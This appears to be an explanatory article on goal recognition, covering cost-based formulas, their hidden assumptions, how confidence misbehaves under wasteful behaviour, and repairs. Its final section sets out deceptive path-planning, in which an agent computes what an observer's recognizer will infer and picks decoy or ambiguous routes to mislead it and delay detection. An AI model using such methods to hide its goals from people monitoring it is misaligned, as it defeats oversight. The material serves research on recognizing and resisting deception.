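# Goal recognition when the observed agent may be deceptive

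## What is goal recognition, and what does it assume about the agent?

Goal recognition is the task of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from its behaviour. The agent may be a person, a robot or a program, and the recognizer is the system that draws the inference. The problem goes back at least to the 1970s. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) reports that early methods helped dialogue systems work out what a user wanted. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (Pereira, 2020) lists later applications, including elder care, educational software, traffic monitoring and crime prevention.

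A building has cameras in its corridors, a reading room open to anyone, and a records room for staff only. A visitor enters through the main door and turns into the east corridor, which leads to both rooms. A guard wants to know where the visitor is going before the visitor gets there.

A recognizer for this building needs five inputs. The domain model describes the possible situations, the actions available in each, and each action's effects and cost (say, one unit per step walked). The start state puts the visitor at the main door. The candidate goals are a fixed list, here the two rooms. The observations are the actions the cameras have recorded so far, in order but possibly with gaps. The priors are the probabilities of the goals before any actions are observed. The recognizer uses these inputs to compute a probability for each candidate goal. The observer is the guard, who uses that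 output and may act on it.

For a long time, most recognizers searched a plan library, a stock of known ways of reaching each goal, for entries that fit the observations. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, gives an example with four activities: hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a check. Hunting and robbing both involve getting a gun, while robbing and cashing a check both involve going to a bank. When someone gets a gun, the recognizer infers that they are either hunting or robbing a bank. This inference depends on a "closed world" assumption that the library lists every activity that could include getting a gun. If the same person then goes to a bank, they could be getting cash for a hunting trip, but Kautz's theory assumes, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that all the observed actions belong to one activity. The recognizer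 therefore infers robbery, which follows validly from the assumptions but is false if the person is a hunter who needs cash.

Plan libraries are fast and accurate where they exist, but Pereira points out that writing one is laborious and takes a lot of domain knowledge. Kautz's approach also suits only stereotyped behaviour, since it cannot recognize a plan that isn't in the library.

### From costs to probabilities

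Cost-based recognition drops the library. It keeps the domain model and calls a planner, a program that searches for a cheap sequence of actions from the start state to a goal, whenever it needs a plan to compare with the observations. Much later work builds on the version that Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, published in 2010. A year earlier the same two researchers had proposed a stricter method, which retained a goal only if some optimal plan for it fitted the observations. A single wasted step could then eliminate every goal on the list. The 2010 method ranks the goals instead, starting from Bayes' rule:

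P(G | O) = α · P(O | G) · P(G)

P(G) is the prior of goal G, P(O | G) is the likelihood of the observations O if the agent is pursuing G, and α is the constant that makes the results sum to 1. The likelihood is the hard part, since nobody has a table of how often people bound for the reading room take the east corridor. Ramírez and Geffner obtain it from costs. For each goal the planner solves two problems. It looks for the cheapest plan that contains the observed actions in their order, at cost c(G, O), and for the cheapest plan that does not, at cost c(G, not-O). Subtracting one from the other gives the cost difference:

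Δ(G, O) = c(G, O) − c(G, not-O)

This is the extra cost of reaching the goal by way of the observed actions. The next step is to assume that the probability of a course of action falls off exponentially with its cost, at a rate set by a positive constant β:

P(O | G) = α′ · exp(−β · c(G, O))

P(not-O | G) = α′ · exp(−β · c(G, not-O))

Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes α′ and leaves exp(−β · Δ). An agent either complies with the observations or does not, so the two likelihoods must add up to 1. Solving for the upper one gives

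P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · Δ(G, O)))

which is the goal's score. The recognizer multiplies each score by the prior of its goal and then normalises, that is, divides by the sum over all the candidate goals.

Suppose the visitor can reach either room in 20 steps without the east corridor, but going through it takes 21 steps to the reading room and 23 to the records room. The cost differences are then 1 and 3. With β = 1, the scores are 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.269 for the reading room and 1/(1 + e³) ≈ 0.047 for the records room. With equal priors, dividing each score by their sum, about 0.316, gives the reading room a probability of about 0.85 and the records room about 0.15. If the guard knows that only one visitor in ten goes to the records room, its probability falls to about 0.02.

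Both raw scores in this case are well below one half, because the corridor is a detour whichever room the visitor wants. Normalising the scores hides how low they are. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) showed that, as a result, the formula can produce more confident predictions as the behaviour makes less sense.

The constant β controls how sharply the recognizer separates the goals. For the same visitor, the two goals have probabilities of 0.53 and 0.47 at β = 0.1, and 0.98 and 0.02 at β = 2. With equal priors, β changes the gap between the goals' probabilities but not their order. Ramírez's doctoral thesis, which Masters and Sardina quote, describes β as a way for the developer to soften the assumption that the agent is rational. Setting β low means assuming that the agent does not care much about cost. The thesis sets β to 1, and the method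 does not adjust it to the agent being observed.

The cost difference Δ can also be zero or negative. Ramírez and Geffner describe an agent that moves only horizontally and vertically on a grid, with three possible goals above it: M straight ahead, L to the left and R to the right. The agent first moves up, which is on a shortest path to all three goals. Avoiding that move would add two steps to the path to M but none to the path to L or R, because the agent could start sideways instead. So Δ is −2 for M and 0 for L and R, and at β = 1 with equal priors, M gets a probability of 0.47 and L and R get 0.27 each. M ranks highest because the move is more likely under M than under L or R. The recognizer can therefore favour M even when the agent is following an optimal plan for L.

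The method makes one approximation unrelated to the agent's character. It uses the lowest-cost plan to represent all plans. If a goal has four plans tied for the lowest cost and only one fits the observations, the formula gives the goal a score of one half, although counting the plans would give one quarter. Ramírez and Geffner accept this as reasonable when low-cost plans are much more probable than high-cost ones.

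They tested the method on six planning domains, from stacking blocks into words to working out which meal someone was preparing, and revealed between 10% and 100% of the actions in a hidden plan. With an optimal planner, the true goal was among the top-ranked goals in at least 75% of problems when the recognizer was given a tenth of the actions, and in every problem once it was given half. None of the hidden plans came from an agent that was trying to mislead, though the plans were suboptimal in two of the domains and optimal in the other four. In one domain the agent was a hacker attacking servers, but it still took the shortest way to the target.

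### Rationality, honesty and three other assumptions

The 0.85 for the reading room depends on beliefs about the visitor, the building and the cameras that are easy to run together.

Rationality is the one assumption that is explicit in the formula. An agent pursuing a goal is assumed to be more likely to choose a low-cost plan for it than a high-cost one. *What's the Context?*, Masters and Vered's 2021 survey of assumptions in the field, found that some papers use "rational" for an agent that is strictly optimal and others for one that is merely sensitive to cost. The looser sense is more useful. Judging behaviour to be irrational also takes some care, because the recognizer does not know the goal. Masters and Sardina imagine a cook who may be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. Peeling potatoes and filling a pan with water is a poor way to start on fried eggs but a fine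 way to start on boiled potatoes, so it gives an observer no reason to call the cook irrational. Heating the oven does not help with any of the three dishes, so an observer can call it irrational without knowing which one the cook has in mind.

That verdict, however, depends on the goal list being complete. A cook who heats the oven may be baking bread, which is not on the list. Similarly, a visitor to the building may be looking for the toilets, not either of the two listed rooms. Normalisation makes the probabilities of those two rooms add up to 1, so the recognizer cannot return "neither".

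Goal recognition also requires a correct cost model. The recognizer uses its designer's view of costs, which may differ from the agent's. A visitor in a wheelchair who takes a longer route to avoid stairs is taking the lowest-cost route available and hiding nothing, but a recognizer that measures only distance will treat the route as a detour. Masters and Vered note that an agent that is optimal under its own costs can look "downright irrational" to an observer who uses different ones.

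The method also depends on reliable observations. Missing observations do little harm, because a plan only has to contain the observed actions in the right order and may contain others in between. A false observation does more harm, because the planner must then build plans around an action that never took place. Masters and Vered complain that the literature uses "noise" both for false observations and for real but inefficient behaviour, so a researcher may believe a system handles both when it handles only one. Ramírez and Geffner, for example, call an agent's roundabout path a "noisy walk", although the agent really took every step.

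The formula implicitly assumes that the agent is honest, meaning that it does not alter its behaviour to mislead whoever is watching. The likelihood P(O | G) depends on the goal and on costs, but not on anything the agent may believe about cameras or guards. Albrecht and Stone, writing about models of agents in general, list among the common assumptions that the modeller knows which factors drive the agent's decisions. They warn that predictions can become very unreliable when this is false and the factors cannot be reconstructed from the agent's history. A camera that a visitor has noticed is such a factor. A developer who doubts the agent's rationality can lower β, but the formula has no comparable parameter for doubts about honesty.

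Whether an agent is rational does not determine whether it is honest. The agent on the grid that wants to reach L has several shortest paths. If it picks one that begins with a step up to make the observer think of M, it is both rational and deceptive. A visitor who misreads the signs, walks past the reading room twice and doubles back through the lobby takes a longer route than necessary for every room on the list, but does not intend to mislead anyone. An agent can also deceive by taking a long detour towards a room it does not want. To a recognizer that compares only path costs, this agent, the lost visitor and the visitor in the wheelchair may look alike. Masters and Sardina name deliberate deception, real irrationality and an unanticipated cost model as reasons why an agent may seem less rational than expected.

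### Keyhole, intended and adversarial recognition

Researchers have standard terms for the agent's attitude to being watched. Kautz, following earlier work on dialogue, distinguishes two cases. In intended recognition, the agent deliberately acts to make its purpose clear, like a visitor who waves a library card at the guard. In keyhole recognition, the agent goes about its business without trying to make its purpose clear, and the observer watches as if through a keyhole. Later authors add a case in which the agent obstructs the observer by hiding its goal or suggesting a false one. Masters and Sardina call this deceptive or adversarial recognition.

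Surveys differ on whether the agent in keyhole recognition must be unaware of the recognition process. Meneguzzi and Pereira, in *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning* (2021), describe the agent as unaware of it. Masters and Vered describe the agent as either unaware of it or unaffected by it. Their definition seems better, since most people in a building with cameras know about them and still walk to the reading room in the usual way.

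Goal recognition is usually called adversarial only when the agent obstructs it. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka's *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior* instead uses "adversary" for an agent whose plans or goals oppose the observer's. A thief who does not know that a corridor is being watched is an adversary in this sense, but recognizing what the thief is trying to do is still a keyhole problem. Opposed goals give an agent a motive to obstruct the observer, but they do not show that it is doing so.

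Masters and Vered add that these labels describe the observer's point of view. A recognizer built for keyhole recognition treats every agent as a keyhole agent, even one that chooses its actions to influence what the recognizer infers. They call such an observer naive.

### Which assumptions do papers leave unstated?

Masters and Vered reviewed the work of the main contributors to goal recognition with domain models and identified 20 assumptions. For each, they identified a default, which is what seems to hold when a paper doesn't address the matter. By default, the agent is a keyhole agent that is sensitive to cost, shares the observer's model of the world, and has a single goal that never changes. The observations are accurate, and all goals are initially equally probable. The default is usually the simplest option and the least realistic.

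Researchers tend to work on the assumptions that papers state. Masters and Vered trace several cases in which a paper named a limitation and a later paper removed it. For instance, one group repeatedly noted that its methods required actions whose outcomes were certain, and others later extended the approach to actions with uncertain outcomes. This pattern comes from a table of a few dozen papers, so it is weak evidence, but it plausibly explains why unstated assumptions persist.

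Meneguzzi and Pereira's survey gives a rough idea of how common these assumptions are. Of the 16 entries in its overview of the field, 15 assume a keyhole agent. Four make no assumption about optimality, but they still assume a keyhole agent. Some of these four measure how many landmarks the agent has already achieved, where a landmark is a condition that every valid plan for a goal must bring about at some point. The only entry marked as adversarial is the method Masters and Sardina proposed in 2019, which lowers its confidence when the agent's behaviour is inefficient for every candidate goal. It therefore does not react to an agent that picks a misleading route from among equally efficient ones. Meneguzzi and Pereira also report that virtually no approach uses real priors, although the mathematics allows for them, and they consider this a possible opening for deception.

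Since then, much research has moved to recognizers that learn from data and need no hand-written domain model. *A Survey on Model-Free Goal Recognition* (Amado, Paster Shainkopf and colleagues, 2024) covers 22 such approaches, so we can use it to check the defaults again.

| Assumption | Default in 2021 (Masters and Vered) | Learned recognizers in 2024 (Amado and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality | Agent is sensitive to cost, if not optimal | Methods that train on recorded plans take them to be optimal or at least rational |
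| Honesty | Keyhole agent | Keyhole agent still common; the taxonomy has no category for the agent's attitude to the recognizer |
| Complete goal list | Suggested as a topic for future work | True goal is on the list by definition |
| Correct cost model | Agent and observer share one model | Recognizer learns an approximate model or works without one |
| Reliable observations | Accurate, though some may be missing | 6 of 22 approaches handle false observations |

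The clearest change is in the cost model, though it partly replaces one assumption with another. A recognizer that learns from recorded plans no longer needs hand-written step costs, but it depends on the recordings being typical of the agents it will observe.

More recent papers show the same unevenness. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) identifies another assumption in earlier work, that the observer cannot move to get a better view. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) still describes the cost-based formulation as grounded in the agent's rationality, and *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) keeps Ramírez and Geffner's problem definition, with its fixed set of possible goals. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) makes the most direct attempt to loosen the rationality assumption. It learns from demonstrations how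 agents behave when they pursue each goal, including inefficient or consistently biased behaviour, and then scores new observations against what it has learned. In tests with a closed list of goals, it beat standard recognizers based on reinforcement learning on both inefficient and biased agents. Such a recognizer could learn that people heading for the records room tend to dawdle if the demonstrations show this, but it would presumably need demonstrations of visitors hiding that destination to learn how they do it.

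## Why can a recognizer grow more confident as behaviour makes less sense?

A guard who sees a visitor wandering in circles would normally become less sure of where the visitor is going. Masters and Sardina argue that a recognizer should react the same way. As behaviour departs further from every efficient plan, the probabilities should even out until, in the extreme case, all the goals look equally likely. They found that neither of two well-known cost-based formulas reliably does this. Ramírez and Geffner's formula can make the recognizer more confident in its top-ranked goal, and the other, which uses ratios of costs, shifts probability towards whichever goal has the highest cost to reach.

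### Waste that does not depend on the goal

The observer does not know the real goal, so a useful definition of irrational behaviour cannot refer to it. Suppose the cook with three possible dishes gets out the frying pan, then peels potatoes, then opens a can of soup. This behaviour is irrational even though each action suits one of the dishes, because the sequence as a whole is wasteful for all three.

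Masters and Sardina turn this into two definitions that compare one observation sequence, O′, with another, O. As before, c(G, O) is the cost of the lowest-cost plan for goal G that contains O.

- O′ is strictly less rational than O if c(G, O′) is greater than c(G, O) for every candidate goal.
- O′ is uniformly less rational than O if, in addition, the extra cost c(G, O′) − c(G, O) is the same for every candidate goal.

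A visitor who circles the lobby once and returns to the main door adds the same number of steps to both possible trips, so the circuit is uniformly wasteful. If the visitor instead goes partway down a side passage, adding 4 steps to a trip to the reading room and 10 to one to the records room, the behaviour is strictly less rational than going straight, but not uniformly so.

An agent can also waste steps uniformly without looping. It can end up in a different place that is as far from each goal as where it started, or zigzag in a way that makes the same progress towards every goal. In every case, the extra steps carry no information about which goal the agent has, so they give the recognizer no reason to favour its first choice more than before.

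### Where the extra confidence comes from

In the earlier example, the east corridor had a cost difference of 1 for the reading room and 3 for the records room, which gave the reading room a probability of about 0.85. Now suppose the visitor wastes 5 steps circling in the corridor. The cost differences rise to 6 and 8, and the scores become 1/(1 + e⁶) ≈ 0.00247 and 1/(1 + e⁸) ≈ 0.00034. After normalisation, the reading room has a probability of about 0.88. The recognizer has become more confident in the reading room, even though both scores have fallen by a factor of more than 100 and neither goal now explains the behaviour nearly as well.

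This happens with any amount of uniform waste. Let the leading goal have cost difference a, and let some other goal have cost difference a + d, where d is positive. With β = 1 and equal priors, the odds of the leader against the other goal are the ratio of their scores:

(1 + exp(a + d)) / (1 + exp(a)) = exp(d) − (exp(d) − 1) / (1 + exp(a))

Uniform waste increases a and leaves d unchanged. As a grows, the fraction on the right shrinks, so less is subtracted from exp(d) and the odds rise. The leading goal's odds rise in this way against every other goal on the list, so its probability must rise too. For other values of β, the same argument holds with βa and βd in place of a and d.

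The recognizer grows more confident because of the "+1" in the score, as Masters and Sardina show by comparing 1/(1 + exp(Δ)) with the simpler 1/exp(Δ). Adding 1 to the denominator lowers a score by a larger proportion when Δ is small, so it lowers the leading goal's score most. In the corridor example, it lowers the reading room's score by 27% and the records room's by only 5%. After the 5 wasted steps, the reductions are just 0.25% and 0.03%, so the +1 barely reduces the reading room's relative lead, and the recognizer becomes more confident in that goal.

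The formula includes the 1 because the likelihoods of complying and not complying with the observations must add up to 1, so no score can exceed 1. Scores near this limit are compressed, which reduces the differences between goals. Wasteful behaviour lowers the scores into a range where the curve is nearly exponential and those differences show in full.

The rise is limited because the odds can never exceed exp(d). In the two-room example, the probability of the reading room cannot rise above 0.881, however long the visitor circles.

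The theorem also has an exception. Its proof assumes that uniform waste raises every cost difference by the same amount, but the second term of a cost difference, c(G, not-O), can change too. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, showed when this matters. If some cheapest plan for a goal avoids the observations, the second term equals c(G), the cost of the cheapest plan overall. If every cheapest plan contains the observations, the second term is higher than c(G), which is why the grid agent's first step up favoured M, at 0.47, over L and R. If that agent goes up, down and up again, it has wasted two steps whatever its goal. But no shortest path to M contains all three moves, so the cost difference is now 2 for every goal and M drops to one third. The theorem therefore needs the condition that the second term stays the same, as it does for an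 agent already off the shortest path to every goal.

### What happens if the "+1" is removed?

Without the 1, a goal's score is exp(−β · Δ), and the odds between two goals are exp(β · d). Waste that adds the same amount to every cost difference now cancels out, so in the two-room example the reading room has a probability of 0.88 both before and after the 5 wasted steps. The score is no longer itself a probability, since it can exceed 1 (a cost difference of −2 gives 7.4), but normalising the scores converts them to probabilities.

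This stops confidence from rising with uniform waste, but Masters and Sardina wanted it to fall, and it does not. For an agent moving on a map, c(G, O) is the cost of the path so far plus the cost of the cheapest route from the agent's current location to G. The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out in the exponential form, and the probabilities depend only on where the agent started and where it is now.

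Masters and Sardina present this as an advantage. Their example is an airport where security staff want to know which gate a traveller is heading to. The traveller may cross the terminal several times to buy a newspaper, use the toilet and get coffee, but one sighting ranks the gates in the same order as a full record of those movements would, so staff need far less tracking. It also means that the gates get the same probabilities whether the traveller spent an hour going round in circles or walked straight to the same spot.

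### Loops and zigzags on a grid

Masters and Sardina illustrate this on a small grid with three goals, where a horizontal or vertical step costs 1 and a diagonal step costs √2. One agent follows what looks like a shortest path to goal 1 until it reaches a cell labelled v. It then repeatedly walks in a loop that returns to v.

At β = 1, Ramírez and Geffner's formula gives goal 1 a probability of 0.969 on the first visit to v and 0.984 on every later visit, to three decimal places. The increase is small because the probability was already close to 1. At β = 0.1 it rises more, from 0.420 on the first visit to 0.466 on the second, 0.479 on the third and 0.482 on the tenth. The anomaly is therefore larger in this example at the lower β, even though a low β is meant for agents whose rationality is in doubt. The exponential form gives the same probability on every visit, 0.984 at β = 1 and 0.482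 at β = 0.1.

An agent that loops back to its starting point instead of to v produces no anomaly. It has given no evidence for any goal, so all three keep a probability of one third.

In the second example, the agent zigzags. It again heads for goal 1 by way of v, then veers off and passes through four more cells, w, x, y and z. At w the formula gives goal 3 a probability of 0.98. About half a dozen steps later, at y, it gives goal 1 a probability of 0.995, which is higher than the 0.969 that goal 1 had when the agent was still on a shortest path to it. An observer who looked only at w or only at y would think they knew the agent's goal.

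These reversals have a different cause from the rise under looping. The goal ranking depends on the agent's current location, so it changes whenever the agent moves far enough, and earlier reversals don't affect the result. Removing the "+1" doesn't change this.

Using each result as the prior for the next step can steady a recognizer. Masters, Kirley and Smith (2021) tried this in *Extended Goal Recognition* with Ramírez and Geffner's "noisy walk", which has six possible goals. The probabilities became steadier, but a neighbouring goal remained the favourite even after the agent had arrived at the real one. This is probably because each cost difference already covers the whole path so far, so feeding the results back in counts the early steps many times. Masters and colleagues offer the method as a model of how people cling to a first impression, which a deceptive agent could exploit, and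 the error is useful for that purpose. When the aim is to find the real goal, the method reduces reversals but makes early mistakes harder to correct.

### Using a ratio of costs instead

The other formula that Masters and Sardina examined comes from Vered, Kaminka and Biham's *Online Goal Recognition through Mirroring*. For each goal, it divides the lowest cost of reaching the goal by the lowest cost of reaching it through the observations, c(G) / c(G, O), and then normalises the results. This ratio is 1 if the agent has wasted nothing on the way to the goal, and it falls as the waste grows.

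Vered and colleagues used a ratio because earlier research had found that it agrees with people's judgements of intention, and because they thought a difference would be misleading for long paths, since a detour of 10 steps means more on a short trip than on a long one. They compared the two on 12 problems in a three-dimensional space with six possible destinations. Half the paths were close to optimal, and the other half had detours that passed near the wrong destinations. The ratio clearly beat the difference on all three measures: how early the recognizer settled on the right goal, how highly it ranked that goal along the way, and how often it ranked it first.

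The trouble starts when the visitor wastes many steps. Suppose the reading room is 20 steps from the main door and the records room is 40. The visitor takes 10 steps along the shortest route to the reading room, which would add 10 steps to a trip to the records room. The reading room scores 20/20 = 1 and the records room 40/50 = 0.8, so the reading room leads by 0.56 to 0.44. The visitor then walks in circles. After 10 wasted steps, the scores are equal, at 20/30 and 40/60. After 30, they are 20/50 and 40/80, and the records room leads by 0.56 to 0.44 because it is farther away, even though the visitor's only informative steps were towards the reading room.

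This happens because the same number of wasted steps changes a ratio less when the trip is long. As the waste grows, the probabilities approach the proportions of the original distances, here one third and two thirds. Masters and Sardina proved that, with enough uniform waste, a more distant goal always overtakes a nearer one. On their zigzag path, the ratio formula ranks goal 1, the most distant, first at x, y and z, although the cost differences favour goal 2 at x and goal 3 at z. They also note that a method by Sohrabi and colleagues has the opposite bias, because it penalises the optimal path to a distant goal for containing more unobserved actions.

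The ratio formula also gives low confidence when the agent acts efficiently. At v, with the agent on a shortest path to goal 1, it gives that goal a probability of only 0.45. A guard's alarm set to go off at 0.5 may never sound.

The tests by Vered and colleagues are still useful evidence despite these findings. Their detours were presumably too small for the drift to matter much, and they compared rankings on real recognition problems, which Masters and Sardina did not do in 2019. Which formula ranks goals better in ordinary use is still an open question, but the theorem shows that the ratio's ranking cannot be trusted when the agent does not seem to be heading toward any goal.

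### Letting the behaviour set β

Although the normalised ratio is a poor guide to which goal the agent has, the ratio before normalisation contains something useful. If it is low for every goal on the list, the agent has wasted effort whatever it wants. Masters and Sardina therefore take the highest of the ratios as their rationality measure:

RM(O) = the maximum, over all candidate goals G, of c(G) / c(G, O)

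The measure is 1 when the observations fit an optimal plan for at least one goal, and it falls towards 0 as waste increases. Taking the maximum means that only the best-fitting goal counts, so peeling potatoes does not lower the measure as long as boiled potatoes are one of the possible goals.

The repaired formula uses the exponential score, exp(−β · Δ), with a β that depends on the observations:

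β = RM(O)^γ

γ is a positive constant that controls how quickly confidence drops. In the corridor example, both rooms are 20 steps away by the best route, and the corridor makes the trips 21 and 23 steps long. The rationality measure is 20/21 ≈ 0.95. With γ = 2, β is 0.91 and the reading room gets a probability of 0.86. After 5 wasted steps, the trips are 26 and 28 steps long, the measure is 20/26 ≈ 0.77, β is 0.59, and the probability falls to 0.77. After 20 wasted steps, the probability is 0.62. With the original formula, it rose to 0.88 over the same steps.

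On the grid, where Masters and Sardina also set γ to 2, the recognizer now becomes less confident as the agent loops, as they intended. The probability of Goal 1 is 0.984 on the first visit to v, 0.575 on the second, 0.430 on the third and 0.338 on the tenth, when the three goals are almost equally likely. The repair adds little computation. It needs one more planner call per goal to find c(G), which the recognizer can do in advance because c(G) does not depend on the observations.

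The probabilities depend a good deal on γ. With 5 wasted steps in the corridor, the reading room has a probability of 0.82 if γ is 1 and 0.67 if γ is 4. The 2019 paper gives no rule for choosing γ, so although the developer no longer has to guess how rational the agent is, they still have to decide how much irrationality should affect the probabilities.

The measure is still biased towards distant goals, because it takes the highest ratio and the same waste lowers a distant goal's ratio least. Suppose a visitor walks 20 steps in circles in the lobby, and both rooms are 20 steps away. The measure is 20/40 = 0.5. Adding an annex 180 steps away to the list of goals raises the measure to 180/200 = 0.9, although the visitor's behaviour is the same. Similarly, at z, the end of the zigzag, goal 1 determines the measure even though the formula ranks it last.

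The measure also can never rise within one record, because each new observation further constrains the plan and so the best plan that fits them all never improves. If a visitor gets lost in the lobby and then walks purposefully to the reading room, the measure still penalizes them for getting lost. Masters and Sardina leave to future work how to restore confidence when an agent seems to be back on track.

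The rationality measure also does not distinguish wasteful behaviour from faulty data. If a camera wrongly reports the visitor in the west wing, the measure falls just as it would after a real detour. Masters and Vered reserve the word "noise" for such false reports, citing both the 2019 paper and its successor in *Artificial Intelligence*, *Expecting the unexpected* (Masters and Sardiña, 2021).

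### Other ways of adjusting confidence

*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) uses statistics to develop a similar idea for a robot that helps a person steer it and must infer what the person intends. The robot estimates a separate β for each possible intent by finding the value that makes the person's input most probable. The key quantity is the excess cost, which is the cost so far plus the minimum cost of finishing, minus the minimum cost of the whole task. On a map, this is the simpler form of the cost difference. In the basic version, the estimate of β is proportional to the time observed divided by the excess cost.

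Dividing by the excess cost makes waste lower confidence, as in the repaired formula. But the estimate also grows with time, so if a person steers badly for a few seconds and then well for a minute, most of the lost confidence returns. The observer also learns more from a separate estimate for each intent than from one overall figure. If β is low for every intent, the person may want something that is not on the list. Masters and colleagues instead adjust β according to how closely the latest observation matches what the observer expected, rather than by accumulated waste.

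All these methods treat inefficiency as a reason for doubt, but sometimes it isn't one. Elhadad and colleagues tested an agent on a 9 × 9 grid that made unnecessary turns before every move without changing its path, a habit that GRAIL can learn. With six possible goals and 30% of the trajectory, the version of GRAIL that copies demonstrated behaviour had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.84, while a recognizer based on ordinary reinforcement learning scored 0.57. With two goals and only 10% of the trajectory, GRAIL had no advantage, scoring 0.80 against the other recognizer's 0.83. Each figure is an average over only ten tasks. Even so, the agent's goal was often recognizable from behaviour that would have scored low on the rationality measure.

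People may rely on familiarity in the same way. In the three-dimensional tests by Vered and colleagues, the 19 human participants generally lost more accuracy than the ratio formula did when a path contained a detour, which suggests that they expect efficient movement. But Treger and Kaminka (2021), in *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition*, propose that people first match what they see to plans they know, then infer the goal from those plans. Their preliminary algorithm, which combines known plans with an assumption of rationality, accounted for earlier experimental results significantly better than existing algorithms did. If they are right, familiarity, which the rationality measure ignores, would make a common but wasteful route easier for people to recognize than an efficient but unusual one.

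### The ranking stays as it was

Masters and Sardina designed the repair to change only how confident the recognizer is. For any positive β, a lower cost difference still means a higher probability, so with equal priors the goals rank in the same order as under Ramírez and Geffner's formula. The entries for the zigzag path illustrate this, each giving the leading goal and its probability.

| Cell | Ramírez and Geffner (β = 1) | Vered and colleagues | Repaired formula (γ = 2) |
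|---|---|---|---|
| v | Goal 1, 0.97 | Goal 1, 0.45 | Goal 1, 0.98 |
| w | Goal 3, 0.98 | Goal 3, 0.36 | Goal 3, 0.63 |
| x | Goal 2, 0.61 | Goal 1, 0.37 | Goal 2, 0.39 |
| y | Goal 1, 0.995 | Goal 1, 0.42 | Goal 1, 0.60 |
| z | Goal 3, 0.61 | Goal 1, 0.36 | Goal 3, 0.36 |

The top-ranked goal changes exactly as often under the repaired formula as under the original, but the probabilities are closer together. At z, the most and least likely goals are 0.07 apart, compared with 0.59 under the original. An observer who acts only on probabilities above, say, 0.9 would have acted at v, w and y under the original formula, but only at v under the repaired one. An observer who always acts on the top-ranked goal would act the same way under both.

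Between x and y, however, confidence rises from 0.39 to 0.60, even though, judging by the figures, the path's cost has increased for all three goals. The agent has moved much closer to goal 1, and this extra evidence outweighs the small drop in β. The rise seems reasonable, but it contradicts a theorem in the same paper, which states that the gap between any two goals' probabilities shrinks whenever behaviour becomes strictly less rational. The theorem fails even when restricted to uniform waste. When the agent loops at v, the gap between goals 2 and 3 widens from 0.016 to 0.156, because both probabilities started close to zero. A weaker claim does hold. If priors are equal and waste adds the same amount to every cost difference, the ratio between any two goals' probabilities moves towards 1 and the leading goal's probability falls.

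As β approaches 0, the costs stop mattering and the probabilities converge on the priors, which may be unequal. If nine visitors in ten go to the reading room, the repaired formula gives that room a probability of 0.98 after the walk through the east corridor and 0.94 after another 20 wasted steps, and the probability stays above 0.9 however long the visitor circles. Masters and Sardina suggest that a drop in confidence below some level could serve as a warning of possible deception. With priors like these, a threshold of 0.8 would never trigger the warning. It would be safer to watch the rationality measure, which has fallen to 0.49 after the 20 wasted steps.

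The repair does not change the ranking of the goals, so it cannot correct a wrong ranking. If the real goal is in second place, it stays there however erratic the agent becomes, and the formula can at most bring the two probabilities closer together. When the agent takes no unnecessary steps, the formula does not bring them closer. An agent on a shortest path to goal 1 has a rationality measure of 1, whether goal 1 is its real goal or a decoy, and at v the repair raises the probability of goal 1 from 0.969 to 0.984.

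## How does an agent mislead a recognizer that assumes honesty?

An agent that knows how a recognizer turns behaviour into probabilities can do the same calculation for its own possible routes before it moves, then pick one on which the recognizer will be wrong. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) describes this as goal recognition in reverse. In its example, a convoy takes a VIP to one of five destinations while an enemy watches to learn where to send an assassin.

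On a map with equal priors, the recognizer's ranking of the goals depends only on the start and the agent's current location, so the agent can work out in advance which goal the recognizer will favour at every location. It then looks for a route that avoids the area where the recognizer ranks its real goal first.

### Showing the false and hiding the true

Masters and Sardina take their two basic strategies, simulation (showing something false) and dissimulation (hiding something true), from Bell and Whaley's general theory of deception. A visitor who wants the records room can simulate by walking towards the reading room, or dissimulate by keeping to a corridor that serves both rooms equally well. Masters and Sardina also cite squirrel-inspired robots that visited empty food caches when they believed a rival was watching. These robots kept their food significantly longer than robots that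 didn't use this deception.

The formal definitions apply to each step separately. A step is truthful if it leaves the real goal more probable than every other candidate, and deceptive otherwise. Simulation occurs when a false goal is more probable than the real one, and its size is the difference between their probabilities. If the real goal ties with a false goal for most probable, the step counts only as dissimulation. Masters and Sardina measure dissimulation by Shannon entropy, which is highest when all the goals are equally probable.

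Some researchers dispute that a tie is deceptive. Price, Pereira and colleagues (2023) argue in *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning* that an ambiguous action is essentially truthful, because an observer who believes that the real goal is one of several is correct. Masters and colleagues likewise complain that researchers confuse deception with privacy, whereas military strategists and magicians hide the truth by pointing to a particular falsehood.

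The argument for counting ambiguity as deception is that it can make observations useless to the observer. Masters and Sardina cite a game-theoretic argument by Hespanha that an observer who doesn't know what to believe has to decide as if there had been no observations. They also describe an experiment in which drones had to scout a ground route under surveillance. The drones flew over every road that could carry military traffic, so watching them revealed nothing about the chosen route.

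When a visitor acts ambiguously, the recognizer assigns 50% to each room, so the guard at least knows that the goal is uncertain. A visitor who simulates can make the recognizer assign a high probability to the wrong room. A measure that adds ambiguity and simulation together hides this difference.

### How close can the agent get before the recognizer is right?

Every path ends at the real goal, so every path has a last deceptive point, after which all the steps are truthful. A deceiver wants this point to come late. Masters and Sardina measure lateness by path completion, which is the lowest cost from the start to the goal minus the lowest cost from the current location to the goal. They don't count steps, because a path that stops deceiving after 312 steps, with 200 still to go, gives the observer much more time to react than one that stops after 203 steps, with 10 to go. Circling a decoy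 (a false goal that the agent pretends to pursue) adds deceptive steps but doesn't increase path completion.

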